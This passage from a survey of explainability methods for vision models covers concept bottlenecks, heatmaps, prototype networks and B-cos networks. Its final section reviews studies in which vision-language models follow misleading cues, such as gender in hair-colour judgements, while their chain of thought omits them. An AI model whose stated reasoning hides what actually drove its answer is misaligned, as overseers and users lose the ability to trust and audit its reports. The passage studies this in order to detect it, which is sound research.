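where $\lambda_{\max}$ measures the spread of the features. The error is zero once $k$ reaches $d$, because $d$ random sums of $d$ numbers are generally enough to recover all the numbers. A bottleneck with thousands of concepts may therefore not restrict the classifier at all.

This suggests that we can detect the problem by limiting how many concepts may count. Srivastava and colleagues adjusted the final layers so that each class had nonzero weights for only five concepts on average, and included a bottleneck with random scores for comparison. The table gives species accuracy on CUB for models that use features from CLIP (first column) and a ResNet-18 (second column).

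| Bottleneck | CLIP features | ResNet-18 features |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 25.4% | 68.9% |
| LF-CBM | 31.4% | 53.5% |
| LaBo | 42.0% | – |
| VLG-CBM | 60.4% | 75.8% |

With CLIP's features, all three bottlenecks with meaningful names did better than random scores. With the ResNet's features, random scores beat LF-CBM by 15 percentage points, even with only five concepts per class. This is probably because the ResNet had already learned to recognise the species, so even a few random mixtures of its features contain a lot of information about them.

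Srivastava and colleagues also tested the common practice of showing users only the most important concepts. In versions of LF-CBM and LaBo with no limit on the number of concepts, they deleted all but the five largest weights for each class. This changed 49% of LF-CBM's decisions and 81% of LaBo's. The same deletion changed only 0.12% of decisions in VLG-CBM, which they had trained with a limit. All three models have a transparent final layer, but a list of five concepts accurately summarizes only VLG-CBM's decisions.

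### Repairs and what they achieve

Exact scores can carry hidden information, so one fix is to round each score to yes or no, producing "hard" concepts. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data in which the concepts had no relation to the class. Accuracy was still high with ordinary scores, but fell to about 0.5 with hard concepts, as it should. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts can reveal a surprising amount about the data, because many yes-or-no answers together can identify an image fairly well.

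Hard concepts usually also make a classifier less accurate. Some designers compensate by adding a side channel, a direct path from the image to the final layer. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) argues that this improves accuracy but makes the classifier harder to interpret and interventions less effective. If the final layer can detect a hooked beak through the side channel, changing the score for "hooked beak" may have little effect on the prediction.

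VLG-CBM ties concepts to image regions. A language model lists concepts for each class, and an object detector searches for them in the training photographs. The system discards any concept for which the detector never finds a box with enough confidence, which removes most concepts that aren't visible. The bottleneck learns from the remaining boxes, partly by training on images cropped to them.

A serious flaw in this design was that the detector searched for a concept only in photographs of classes for which the language model had listed it. If "red eye" is listed only for grebes, only grebes can count as having red eyes, and learning the concept is almost the same as learning the species. De Santis and colleagues replaced VLG-CBM's concepts with random words and found that it still roughly matched the original classifier on CUB, using only one or two concepts per decision. Limiting the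 number of concepts can't prevent leakage if a single concept's score can identify a species.

They therefore searched for every concept in photographs of every class. They also changed how they counted concepts, to reflect how much each one contributes to a particular decision. In the grebe example, the contributions to "grebe" have absolute values of 1.4, 1.2 and 0.6. The two largest make up 81% of the total, so covering 95% takes all three. The table shows accuracies when five concepts cover 95% of the total on average.

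| Model | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, without a bottleneck | 76.7% | 76.2% |
| LF-CBM | 58.1% | 62.2% |
| Discover-then-Name, with a CLIP transformer | 48.1% | 60.2% |
| VLG-CBM, with all classes searched | 69.1% | – |
| M-CBM | 73.7% | 72.2% |

M-CBM's accuracy comes within three to four percentage points of that of the original classifiers. On CUB, its real concepts give higher accuracy than random words when three to five concepts contribute to a prediction. With ten or more, the difference disappears and the concepts' names no longer explain the accuracy. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on random words still do much better than chance, so limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

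M-CBM also predicts its own concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.90 on CUB, compared with 0.62 for the repaired VLG-CBM. However, GPT-4.1 produced both the training and test labels, so a systematic mistake in them would not lower the score.

A model can classify accurately even when its concept scores are mostly wrong. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares automatically built bottlenecks with human concept labels. In one test, VLG-CBM had an F1 score of 0.98 for the class but an AUC of 0.32 for the concepts, worse than guessing. In another, its F1 score was only 0.60 for the class, and its AUC was 0.79 for the concepts.

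### Measuring leakage

Leakage is hard to measure on real photographs because the true information in a concept is rarely known. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) used synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage, to test a measure based on mutual information. It detected the expected trends, but the results depended on the classifier they used to estimate the information.

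*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies a similar measure to several designs, subtracting the information in the true concepts from that in the predicted ones. An ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, scored 0.098. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) had already warned that these vectors leave more room for leakage. Another design, ECBM, scored only 0.002, but for a bad reason: it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore reassuring only if the concepts actually determine the answer. (These scores come from a single training run of each model.)

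### What the final layer guarantees

If a linear layer receives only the displayed concept scores, each concept's contribution is exactly the number the model adds to reach its answer. Neither a generated sentence nor a heatmap offers this guarantee. But the guarantee doesn't cover the network that computes the scores, so a score called "red eye" may depend on something else. Prototype networks, which compare parts of an image with stored examples, have a similarly readable last step.

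In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined how serious this gap is for the bird data. They first predicted the species from the attributes that annotators had marked in each photograph. The best predictor was right only 37.5% of the time, while bottleneck models commonly exceed 70% accuracy. The 37.5% figure isn't a strict limit, because the annotations are noisy and a network can detect finer differences than a yes-or-no label records. But the named attributes alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference in accuracy.

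The high concept accuracies on CUB are also less impressive than they look. The species-level labels that Koh and colleagues introduced agree with annotators' judgements of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A network can score well above 82% against these labels by recognising the species and giving its typical attributes, including ones not visible in the photograph. Annotators' mistakes explain some of the disagreement, but agreement rises only to 84% for the judgements they were most certain about.

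Species-level labels also weaken the case for hard concepts, because each species has its own combination of attributes and a list of yes-or-no answers can still identify it. Saralajew and colleagues rounded the concept scores of a joint bottleneck model and tested how well a linear classifier could recover the species from them. Rounding lowered accuracy only from 69.0% to 68.5%. With labels for individual photographs, accuracy fell from 57.2% to 52.1%.

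To find the source of the extra information, they restricted how much of the picture each feature could depend on. They trained the networks on concepts alone, then measured how well a linear classifier could predict the species from the scores.

| Area available to each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
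| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the species information apparently came from outside the small area where a feature such as eye colour is visible. The comparison isn't exact, because the smaller patches required a different network and are too small to show some shapes and patterns. Training the 33-pixel network jointly raised species accuracy to 55.0% but lowered concept accuracy to 70.6%, which supports Margeloiu and colleagues' criticism of joint training.

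Small patches also show where each score comes from. With species-level labels, the patch behind a head concept was close to the head 80% of the time, but the patch behind a body concept was close to the right part only 18% of the time. The network often used the head to score the body, wings and tail, because the head is a good indicator of species and every bird of a species has the same labels. Training on labels for individual photographs lowered the head figure to 59% and raised the body figure to 46%. Tying a score to a small region therefore doesn't ensure that the region is the right one. Margeloiu and colleagues had suspected the same problem in 2021, when heatmaps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, but they doubted that heatmaps were reliable enough to confirm it.

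Another weakness of concept embedding models is that their final layer uses the vectors behind the scores. Saralajew and colleagues tested one that identified species with 76.9% accuracy, but a linear classifier given only its displayed scores reached 69.7%. When they blurred the body part that a concept refers to, the concept's score fell by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely more than when they blurred a random area. The predicted species still changed in 19.4% of cases, and a user who saw only the scores would have found almost no reason for the change.

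An intervention depends on the same link between a score and its name. If the "hooked beak" score actually represents albatrosses in general, a birdwatcher who lowers it after looking at the beak is in effect marking the bird as not an albatross. The correction may still produce the right answer. In an example from De Santis and colleagues, M-CBM misclassified a skin lesion as a basal cell carcinoma because of a high score for "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests", and setting the score to zero led to the correct diagnosis. This proves that the score caused the error, but not that the network had misidentified anything in the picture as such nests.

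## Heatmaps, prototypes and other visual evidence

Unlike a concept score, which names what a classifier detected without locating it, a heatmap marks a region of the picture. The reader still has to guess what about that region mattered. How much a marked region reveals about the prediction depends on how it was marked. Some methods compute the marking after the prediction, as PJ-X does with its pointing map, and others display weights that the network used at one step. A third group of networks reaches its decision by adding up evidence from parts of the picture.

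### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed their method for convolutional networks that already exist, so nobody has to retrain anything. In the last convolutional layer, each filter $k$ has a grid of activations $A^k_{ij}$, one for each cell of the picture. Grad-CAM takes the derivative of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every activation and averages these derivatives over the $Z$ cells to get one weight per filter:

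$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c_{ij}=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The second formula gives the heatmap and sets negative cells to zero because they are likely to belong to other classes. In the networks of the time, the map had 14 by 14 cells, and software then enlarged it to cover the photograph.

Take an invented network with two filters and a 2 by 2 grid. The photograph shows a grebe with its head in the upper right and water across the lower half. The first filter responds to ripples and has an average derivative of 0.5 for "grebe". The second responds to hooked shapes and has an average of −0.5. The weighted sum is

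$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\4&3\end{pmatrix}-0.5\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&-0.5\\2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and after the negative cell becomes zero, only the water is bright. A user would have good reason to suspect that the classifier relies on the background.

Selvaraju and colleagues found a real case of this kind when they trained a network to tell doctors from nurses using pictures from an image search. Its accuracy on new pictures was only 82%, and the heatmaps were bright on faces and hair. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%, which confirmed the cause suggested by the heatmaps.

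Averaging the derivatives can put the bright patch in the wrong place, though. Suppose the first filter's derivatives are 0 in three cells and 2 in the lower right. Their average is still 0.5, so the map doesn't change and the lower left remains brightest, although a small change in the filter's activation there wouldn't affect the score. This can't happen in a network that averages each filter's activations over the whole picture just before a linear last layer, because the derivatives are equal in every cell.

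To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 images and measured how much the score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.254 with Grad-CAM's maps. This is weak, but higher than the 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, an earlier method that traces derivatives back to the pixels and discards negative ones on the way.

Grad-CAM can also draw a map for a class that the network does not predict. In one test, the researchers altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until the network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The map for "tiger cat" still marked the cat. They present this as robustness to manipulated images, but it also means that a map marking the cat is not evidence that the network predicts a cat.

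### Randomising the network

A heatmap that traces the outline of a bird looks convincing. But an edge detector, which involves no trained model at all, traces the outline too. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned:

- **Random weights:** They replace the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compare the new heatmaps with the original.
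- **Random labels:** They shuffle the labels of the training images and train a network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. It can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

Plain derivatives and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps to get finer detail. The maps from both failed methods hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The signs of its values became unrelated to those in the original map almost at once, but the bird remained visible, so a person judging by eye could mistake the heatmap of a network with random weights for a real explanation.

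Grad-CAM's result depends somewhat on how similarity is measured. On a measure that compares visual structure, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed.

Guided Grad-CAM failed even though it had done best in the original evaluation. Its correlation with the covering test was 0.261, slightly above Grad-CAM's. When 54 people compared its maps for two networks that made the same correct predictions, they tended to pick the more accurate network as the more reliable. But the two networks had different architectures, and that alone may have made the maps differ, regardless of the weights.

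The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing the random-weights test as necessary for any explanation method. Passing is not sufficient, because a map can depend on the weights and still mark the wrong region.

### Attention weights

An attention map displays weights that the network actually multiplies its features by, but a region's contribution also depends on the features themselves and on how the next step uses them. If that step takes a weighted sum of the pooled features, with weights $w$, a region with attention weight $a_i$ and features $f_i$ adds $a_i\,(w\cdot f_i)$ to the result. Suppose a grebe's head has an attention weight of 0.9 and the water 0.1, while $w\cdot f$ is 0.1 for the head and 6 for the water. The head then adds 0.09 and the water 0.60, so the map highlights the head although the water contributed almost seven times as much.

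*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) measured this gap in a VQA model by hiding one region at a time. The rank correlation between a region's attention weight and its effect on the answer was 0.10, compared with 0.48 for importance computed from derivatives. Studies of text models had already raised similar doubts about attention. As *AnswerMap* (2026) summarises, Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights can lead to the same prediction, and Serrano and Smith found that attention is only a noisy predictor of the importance of inputs.

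Vision-language models compute attention in dozens of layers, so making a single map requires choosing a layer. *AnswerMap* used the layer that performed best for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, and compared different maps by using each to choose which eighth of a picture to remove. The table shows the share of correct answers that changed. TextVQA contains questions about writing in photographs.

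| How the removed region was chosen | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 53.4% | 22.4% |
| Covering one cell at a time | 48.8% | 18.2% |
| Derivative-based relevance | 36.8% | 17.1% |
| Attention, best layer | 18.8% | 3.0% |
| At random | 8.2% | 4.5% |

On GQA, removing the region with the most attention did no more damage than removing a random one.

The new method in the first row divides the picture into eight horizontal and eight vertical bands, shows the model each band alone, and asks whether the relevant object is there. Each cell's value is the product of the "yes" probabilities for its row and column. For a question about location, a fixed formula computes the answer from the map, which makes this an explicit explanation. For a question with a verbal answer, the model answers in the usual way, and the map comes from 16 separate questions. The map may therefore show where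 the relevant object is without showing how the model used it, and any method that finds the right object will do well in a deletion test. Multiplying the probabilities can also highlight empty areas. If two birds sit in opposite corners, for example, the two empty corners light up too.

Attention is sometimes more informative than this. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) uses a dedicated component to select image regions. Masking the regions this component attended to lowered accuracy on a visual search benchmark from 83.8% to 36.5%, while masking random regions lowered it only to 77.7%.

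Even a map that marks the right evidence may not explain the answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended to the relevant details of altered pictures, such as the legs of three-legged animals, but still got the answer wrong. The paper attributes this to memorised knowledge. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) also reports that models often find the right evidence but fail to use it. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) found almost no correlation between attention patterns and correct answers in three other models, although those models needed attention to function.

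### This looks like that

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a classifier whose evidence consists of comparisons with training photographs. Their network, ProtoPNet, learns ten prototypes for each bird species. A convolutional network divides the picture into 7 by 7 patches and computes a list of features $z$ for each. The similarity between the picture and prototype $p_j$ depends on the patch closest to it:

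$$g_j=\max_{z}\;\log\frac{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p_j\rVert^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite. A linear layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

In the paper's example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 for one of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. Training starts with a weight of 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. With those weights, the two comparisons add $3.954-0.5\times1.447\approx3.23$ to the score for the clay-colored sparrow.

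Training has three stages. The first adjusts the features and prototypes so that each picture has a patch close to a prototype of its own species and none close to those of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the features of the nearest training patch from the same species, so the network can display it as a piece of a real photograph. The third adjusts the weights of the last layer.

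The 2025 review *This looks like what?* gives the usual reasons for calling ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the last layer is linear, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes represent meaningful parts of the data. The first two follow from the design, but the third is an assumption about what the features encode, much like the assumption that a concept score measures the concept it is named after.

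Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested that assumption with a planted cue, a feature added on purpose like the blue square in the earlier grebe example. They saved the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species, out of 200, as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint artefacts that people barely notice. They trained ProtoPNets on the mixture of compressed and uncompressed photographs, then tested them on photographs of the affected species with and without compression. For example, the network matched a head to a head prototype with a high score in the compressed version of a photograph, but the score dropped sharply in the clean version, which looks the same to a person. Accuracy also fell, so the networks had been using the artefacts. The explanation showed two similar bird heads but did not show that the score depended on compression.

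In a second experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues added noise too faint to see, which made the network match a prototype of a bird's head to the bird's stomach with a higher score than for the real head. The network still classified the bird correctly. Such noise doesn't arise by accident, so this is weaker evidence about ordinary use than the JPEG result, which could occur whenever training pictures come from different sources. The researchers don't dispute that prototypes are useful, and they found that data augmentation and training on manipulated images make ProtoPNets more robust but somewhat less accurate. They are more worried about medical images, where a doctor might not notice that a match makes no sense.

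A prototype can also be ambiguous without interference. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) gives an example from a related network, a prototype that responds to both throats and heads, in different colours, and proposes a way to split it.

### Evidence that leaks between parts

Newer prototype networks often use transformers, in which every patch exchanges information with every other through attention, so after a few layers the features at the grebe's head may contain information about the water. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) measured how much such classifiers depend on information from outside the displayed regions by running the network on each region alone. They also retrained the last layers under this restriction. The table shows accuracy on the CUB birds. The ProtoPNet in the table is built on a transformer.

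| Model | Normal | Regions isolated | Isolated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9% | 42.6% | 54.3% |
| ProtoViT | 82.5% | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8% | 55.9% | 85.1% |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.2% | – | 90.7% |

The middle column exaggerates the problem, since a transformer may fail on a lone patch simply because it has never processed one. After retraining, ProtoPNet and ProtoViT did not recover, but PDiscoFormer regained nearly all its accuracy, so its regions did contain enough information to identify the birds.

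When Tomczyk and colleagues painted over a part of a picture in the average colour, five existing part-based and prototype-based models still assigned that part 66% to 86% of its original evidence. Most of that evidence must therefore have come from elsewhere in the picture.

Their own model, IsoPartFormer, processes each part separately and lets two parts exchange information only in an extra term attributed to that pair. The class score is the exact sum of these terms. The rank correlation between a part's stated contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other models. The design guarantees which pixels a term comes from, but not which property of those pixels mattered, so a compression artefact inside the head would still count as evidence from the head. The network also outlines the parts using features that mix information from across the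 image, so the outlines could carry some information from one part to another.

### B-cos networks

Prototype networks make the last step readable. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, changed every layer so that a single sum describes the path from the pixels to the class score. An ordinary unit computes $w^{T}x$, the product of its weights and its input. A B-cos unit scales its weights to length 1 and multiplies the result by a power of the cosine between weights and input:

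$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\;w^{T}x.$$

For a given input, the cosine is just a number, so the unit applies a linear map whose weights happen to depend on the input. A chain of linear maps is itself a linear map, which means that the whole network computes

$$f(x)=W(x)\,x,$$

and input value $i$ contributes $W_{ci}(x)\,x_i$ to the score for class $c$. Adding up the colour channels at each pixel gives a heatmap whose values sum to the score.

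For example, let $B=2$, $x=(3,4)$ and $w=(0.8,0.6)$. The dot product is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is $4.8 \times 0.96 = 4.608$. The effective weights are $(0.768,0.576)$, so each input contributes 2.304.

Böhle and colleagues point out that many ordinary networks also reduce exactly to a linear map for each input, but people can make little sense of it. The cosine is meant to make the map easier to understand. A unit's output can't exceed the length of its input, and reaches that limit only if the weights point in the input's direction. With $w=(1,0)$, the cosine in the example is 0.6 and the output drops from 3 to 1.8. Training for high scores on the correct class therefore pushes the weights to resemble the patterns that identify it, and the rows of $W(x)$ can be displayed as recognisable coloured images.

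An input's contribution is still not the same as the effect of removing it. If the second input in the example becomes 0, the output falls by 2.688 to 1.92, which is more than the input's contribution of 2.304, because the effective weights also change. So although the heatmap correctly divides up the score for this picture, it doesn't predict the score for an edited one.

*B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) extends the method to transformers and argues that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. In the comparison by Tomczyk and colleagues, a B-cos transformer scored 89.2% on dog breeds, better than all six existing models that explain through parts, prototypes or groups of features. On CUB it scored 75.1%, worse than all six. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies the idea to image generators, linking parts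 of the picture to the prompt. Another transformer, in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), adds up a contribution from each patch. When its developers ran the random-weights test, its heatmaps changed substantially, as they should.

### Training a model to use the regions people use

If a heatmap shows that a model depends on the wrong region, one could try to correct the model by training it on the heatmap. VQA models are natural candidates because they often answer from the question alone, for instance "yellow" for any question about the colour of bananas. The VQA-CP dataset reveals this problem by making different answers common in training and testing. For example, the usual answer to "What sport...?" may be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test.

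The method in *Taking a HINT* uses maps from an earlier study, in which people sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer. It computes the importance $\alpha_r$ of each region $r$ from the derivatives of the correct answer's score and compares the order of the regions with the human order. With $S$ for the set of pairs in the wrong order, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{(r',r)\in S}|\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r|+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}.$$

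If the fruit stand has an importance of 0.7 and the bananas 0.2, but people rank the bananas higher, the pair adds 0.5.

HINT raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7% with human maps for only 6% of the data. Applying the same loss to the attention weights instead of the derivatives left accuracy at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that later layers may not use what the model attends to, whereas derivatives depend on the whole network. They conclude that HINT makes a model "right for the right reasons".

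In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with inverted human maps, so that the model learned to depend on irrelevant regions, and again with random maps. They did the same with SCR, a similar method by Wu and Mooney.

| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
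| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |

The model without such training scored 40.1%, and the differences within each column were not statistically significant. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss works as regularisation, disturbing training enough to undo what the model has learned about which answers are common. Two results fit this account. HINT's accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9%, and a much cruder method, which pushes the scores of all answers towards zero on a fixed 1% of the data, reached 48.9% without using any regions.

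The human maps did have some effect on which regions the model used. When they answered correctly, models trained on relevant regions depended on a relevant region more often than models trained on irrelevant or random ones. But they did so for only 30% of correct answers with HINT and 20% with SCR. The improvement in grounding was small, and the gain in accuracy came from something else.

Calling a model "right for the right reasons" therefore involves two claims, that its answers are right and that its reasons are, and each needs separate evidence. Higher accuracy on a difficult test can't establish the second, even when the training was designed to improve the reasons. A human-like heatmap is also weaker evidence after HINT training than before, because the loss rewards that resemblance, so tests that alter the image become more important. The JPEG experiment shows that a model can also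 depend on the right region for the wrong reason.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, argue that such experiments underrate these methods. Training and testing both rely on the assumption that the features of a relevant region contain the information needed for the answer, which is often false. If the features for the bananas don't encode their colour, making the model depend on them can't help it name the colour. When Reich and Schultz corrected for this, they found the methods much more effective. Their argument gives a reason why relevant regions did no better than random ones in 2020, but it doesn't change what produced the gains reported then.

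## Vision-language models that reason before they answer

Many current vision-language models give their reasons in words, in a chain of thought that they write before the answer. Given an image $I$ and a question $Q$, such a model first writes its reasoning $r$ and then draws an answer $a$ from the distribution

$$p(a \mid I, Q, r).$$

These models share features with both the explicit and implicit approaches. As in the explicit approach, the reasoning steps $r$ are readable and come before the answer, so they can influence it. But unlike the final layer of a concept bottleneck model, a vision-language model still has access to the image and the question when it generates its answer. The answer can therefore be independent of $r$, or the model can generate $r$ to fit an answer it has already computed. The reasoning is then a rationalisation, as in the implicit approach.

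Researchers can't tell from the design which of these happens, so they plant cues in the input to see whether the reasoning mentions them, and they alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes.

### Planting cues in text and images

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used 100 questions about which of two objects in a photograph, such as a pillow and a desk, is closer to the camera. A red box marks one object and a blue box marks the other. They made two versions of each question, one with a cue favouring the right answer and one with a cue favouring the wrong answer.

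The text contained three kinds of cue: a hint such as "According to me, the answer is (B)", asterisks around one option, and the order of the options. The picture contained three similar cues: a hint printed on it, a thicker box around one object, and the left-right position of the objects.

If a model's accuracy differs between the two versions, the cue affects its answers. To rule out chance, the researchers counted the pairs that the model got right only with the helpful cue ($a$) and those that it got right only with the misleading one ($b$), and computed

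$$\chi^2=\frac{(a-b)^2}{a+b}.$$

For example, if $a=30$ and $b=10$, the result is $400/40=10$, above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. They analysed the reasoning only for cues that passed this test, and computed the rates from pairs in which the misleading cue had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

GPT-4.1 then labeled each chain of thought "relied" if it gave the cue as a reason for the answer, "discarded" if it mentioned the cue but set it aside, or "unmentioned" if it left the cue out. Since the cue changed the answer in these cases, only "relied" chains count as faithful.

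The study covered 12 models. Six were ordinary vision-language models from the Llama, Qwen and InternVL families. The paper classifies LLaVA-CoT and VLM-R1 as models that learned to reason from example reasoning chains. QVQ, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

Reliance on the cues appeared in the reasoning at a substantial rate only for the last four models. For the other eight, the rate was practically zero, however strongly a cue affected their answers. Even the four models' reasoning rarely referred to cues in the picture. It referred to a written hint fairly often, to a hint printed on the image less often, and almost never to the thickness of a box or the position of the objects. Showing a model 25 solved examples that all followed the cue didn't make its reasoning more likely to refer to the cue.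 These rates may be somewhat too low for o4-mini, because OpenAI provides only a summary of its reasoning.

### Cues that models learn from their training data

The researchers also tested two cues that they hadn't planted. The Waterbirds dataset shows some water birds on land and some land birds on water, so a model that relies on habitat will misclassify those birds. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the task is to decide whether a person's hair is blond. Blond hair is more common among the women in the data, so a model may use gender as a cue. The table shows four of the 12 models.

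| Model | Waterbirds: accuracy when habitat fits | Waterbirds: accuracy when it misleads | Waterbirds: reasoning admits using habitat | CelebA: accuracy when gender fits | CelebA: accuracy when it misleads | CelebA: reasoning admits using gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 75% | 88% | 92% | 82% | 0% |
| LLaVA-CoT | 95% | 36% | 94% | 94% | 87% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 85% | 87% | 93% | 86% | 0% |
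| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 70% | 92% | 87% | 0% |

All 12 models reported relying on habitat, at rates from 41% to 94%. For gender, the rate was 0% for 11 models and 1% for QVQ, although many chains mentioned the person's gender. Models without reinforcement learning reported relying on habitat about as often as the others, so a general inability to report influences can't explain their near-zero rates on planted cues.

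Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that models mention a cue if relying on it seems reasonable. For example, a field guide might recommend considering a bird's habitat, but nobody would recommend judging hair colour by gender. They say they have no theory to explain why models mention some cues and not others. If their suggestion is right, a chain of thought is least likely to reveal bad reasons, which users most need to know about.

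The rate of zero on CelebA is somewhat hard to interpret because the dataset has only one version of each photograph, so nobody can tell which individual answers depended on gender. With a gap of five to ten percentage points, gender may have made no difference to most answers. Leaving it out of those chains would then be correct, but some chains should still have mentioned it.

Sometimes the chain of reasoning contradicts itself. One model noted that a refrigerator looked smaller and more distant than a door, but concluded that the refrigerator was "indeed closer to the camera". The researchers call such reasoning inconsistent and found more of it when the cue favoured the wrong answer. A sudden reversal can therefore be a sign that something other than the stated evidence influenced the answer. This sign is least useful for cues in the picture, which produced fewer reversals and which models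 are also least likely to mention.

### Mentioning a cue and resisting it

In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that mentions misleading cues more often also makes fewer mistakes. They used drawings of coloured polygons, photographs with recoloured objects, and pairs of options from the visual benchmark BLINK. Each question could come with a mark on the image that endorsed an option, a written endorsement, or both. The two could agree or conflict.

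Without any cue, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 50 of 100 polygon questions correctly. It answered 91 correctly with a helpful mark on the image and four with a misleading one. In one example, it correctly called an eight-sided polygon purple, then called it red after the researchers added a misleading cue, and its reasoning didn't mention the cue.

Rahimiakbar and colleagues call an answer a targeted error if it is the wrong option that the cue endorses, and a silent failure if the reasoning also mentions no cue. The two rates are related by

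$$\text{silent failures}=\text{targeted errors}\times(1-q),$$

where $q$ is the share of targeted errors in which the model mentions a cue. Silent failures can therefore become rarer because the model resists more cues or because it mentions more of the cues it follows.

When a written cue was added to a misleading mark on the image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned the cues much more often in its reasoning, but its answers became slightly worse. On the 50 polygon questions that it could answer without a cue, the mark alone led to 44 targeted errors, and the reasoning mentioned the mark in four of them. The rate of silent failures was therefore $0.88\times(1-4/44)=80\%$. Adding a written cue for the same wrong option led to 49 errors, but the reasoning mentioned a cue in 43 of them, so the rate of silent failures fell to $0.98\times(1-43/49)=12\%$.

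The table compares four models on the polygons. Each row includes only questions that the model could answer without a cue.

| Model | Questions | Targeted errors: image cue only | Targeted errors: both cues | Silent failures: image cue only | Silent failures: both cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50 | 88% | 98% | 80% | 12% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48 | 17% | 50% | 4% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33 | 94% | 100% | 12% | 0% |
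| Gemma3-4B | 18 | 83% | 89% | 39% | 61% |

Three of the four models show the same pattern. On the recoloured photographs, both rates rose for all four models, so silent failures don't always drop. Adding text also made the combined cue stronger and easier to mention, so the comparison can't show whether mentioning a cue affects how well a model resists it.

A single score for mentioning cues can hide the same omission that Balasubramanian and colleagues found. Qwen2.5-VL-7B made 49 targeted errors when given both a written cue and a mark on the image. Its reasoning mentioned only the written cue in 35 of them and mentioned the mark in eight.

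Asking the model to describe its evidence and mention any cues didn't reliably reduce targeted errors. On 40 polygon questions, this request eliminated all six silent failures, but targeted errors stayed at 39. Targeted errors increased in seven of 12 combinations of model and task, decreased in three and stayed the same in two. In another test, the written cue included a warning that it came from an earlier annotator and might be wrong. Silent failures fell from 39 to five out of 49, while targeted errors stayed at 43.

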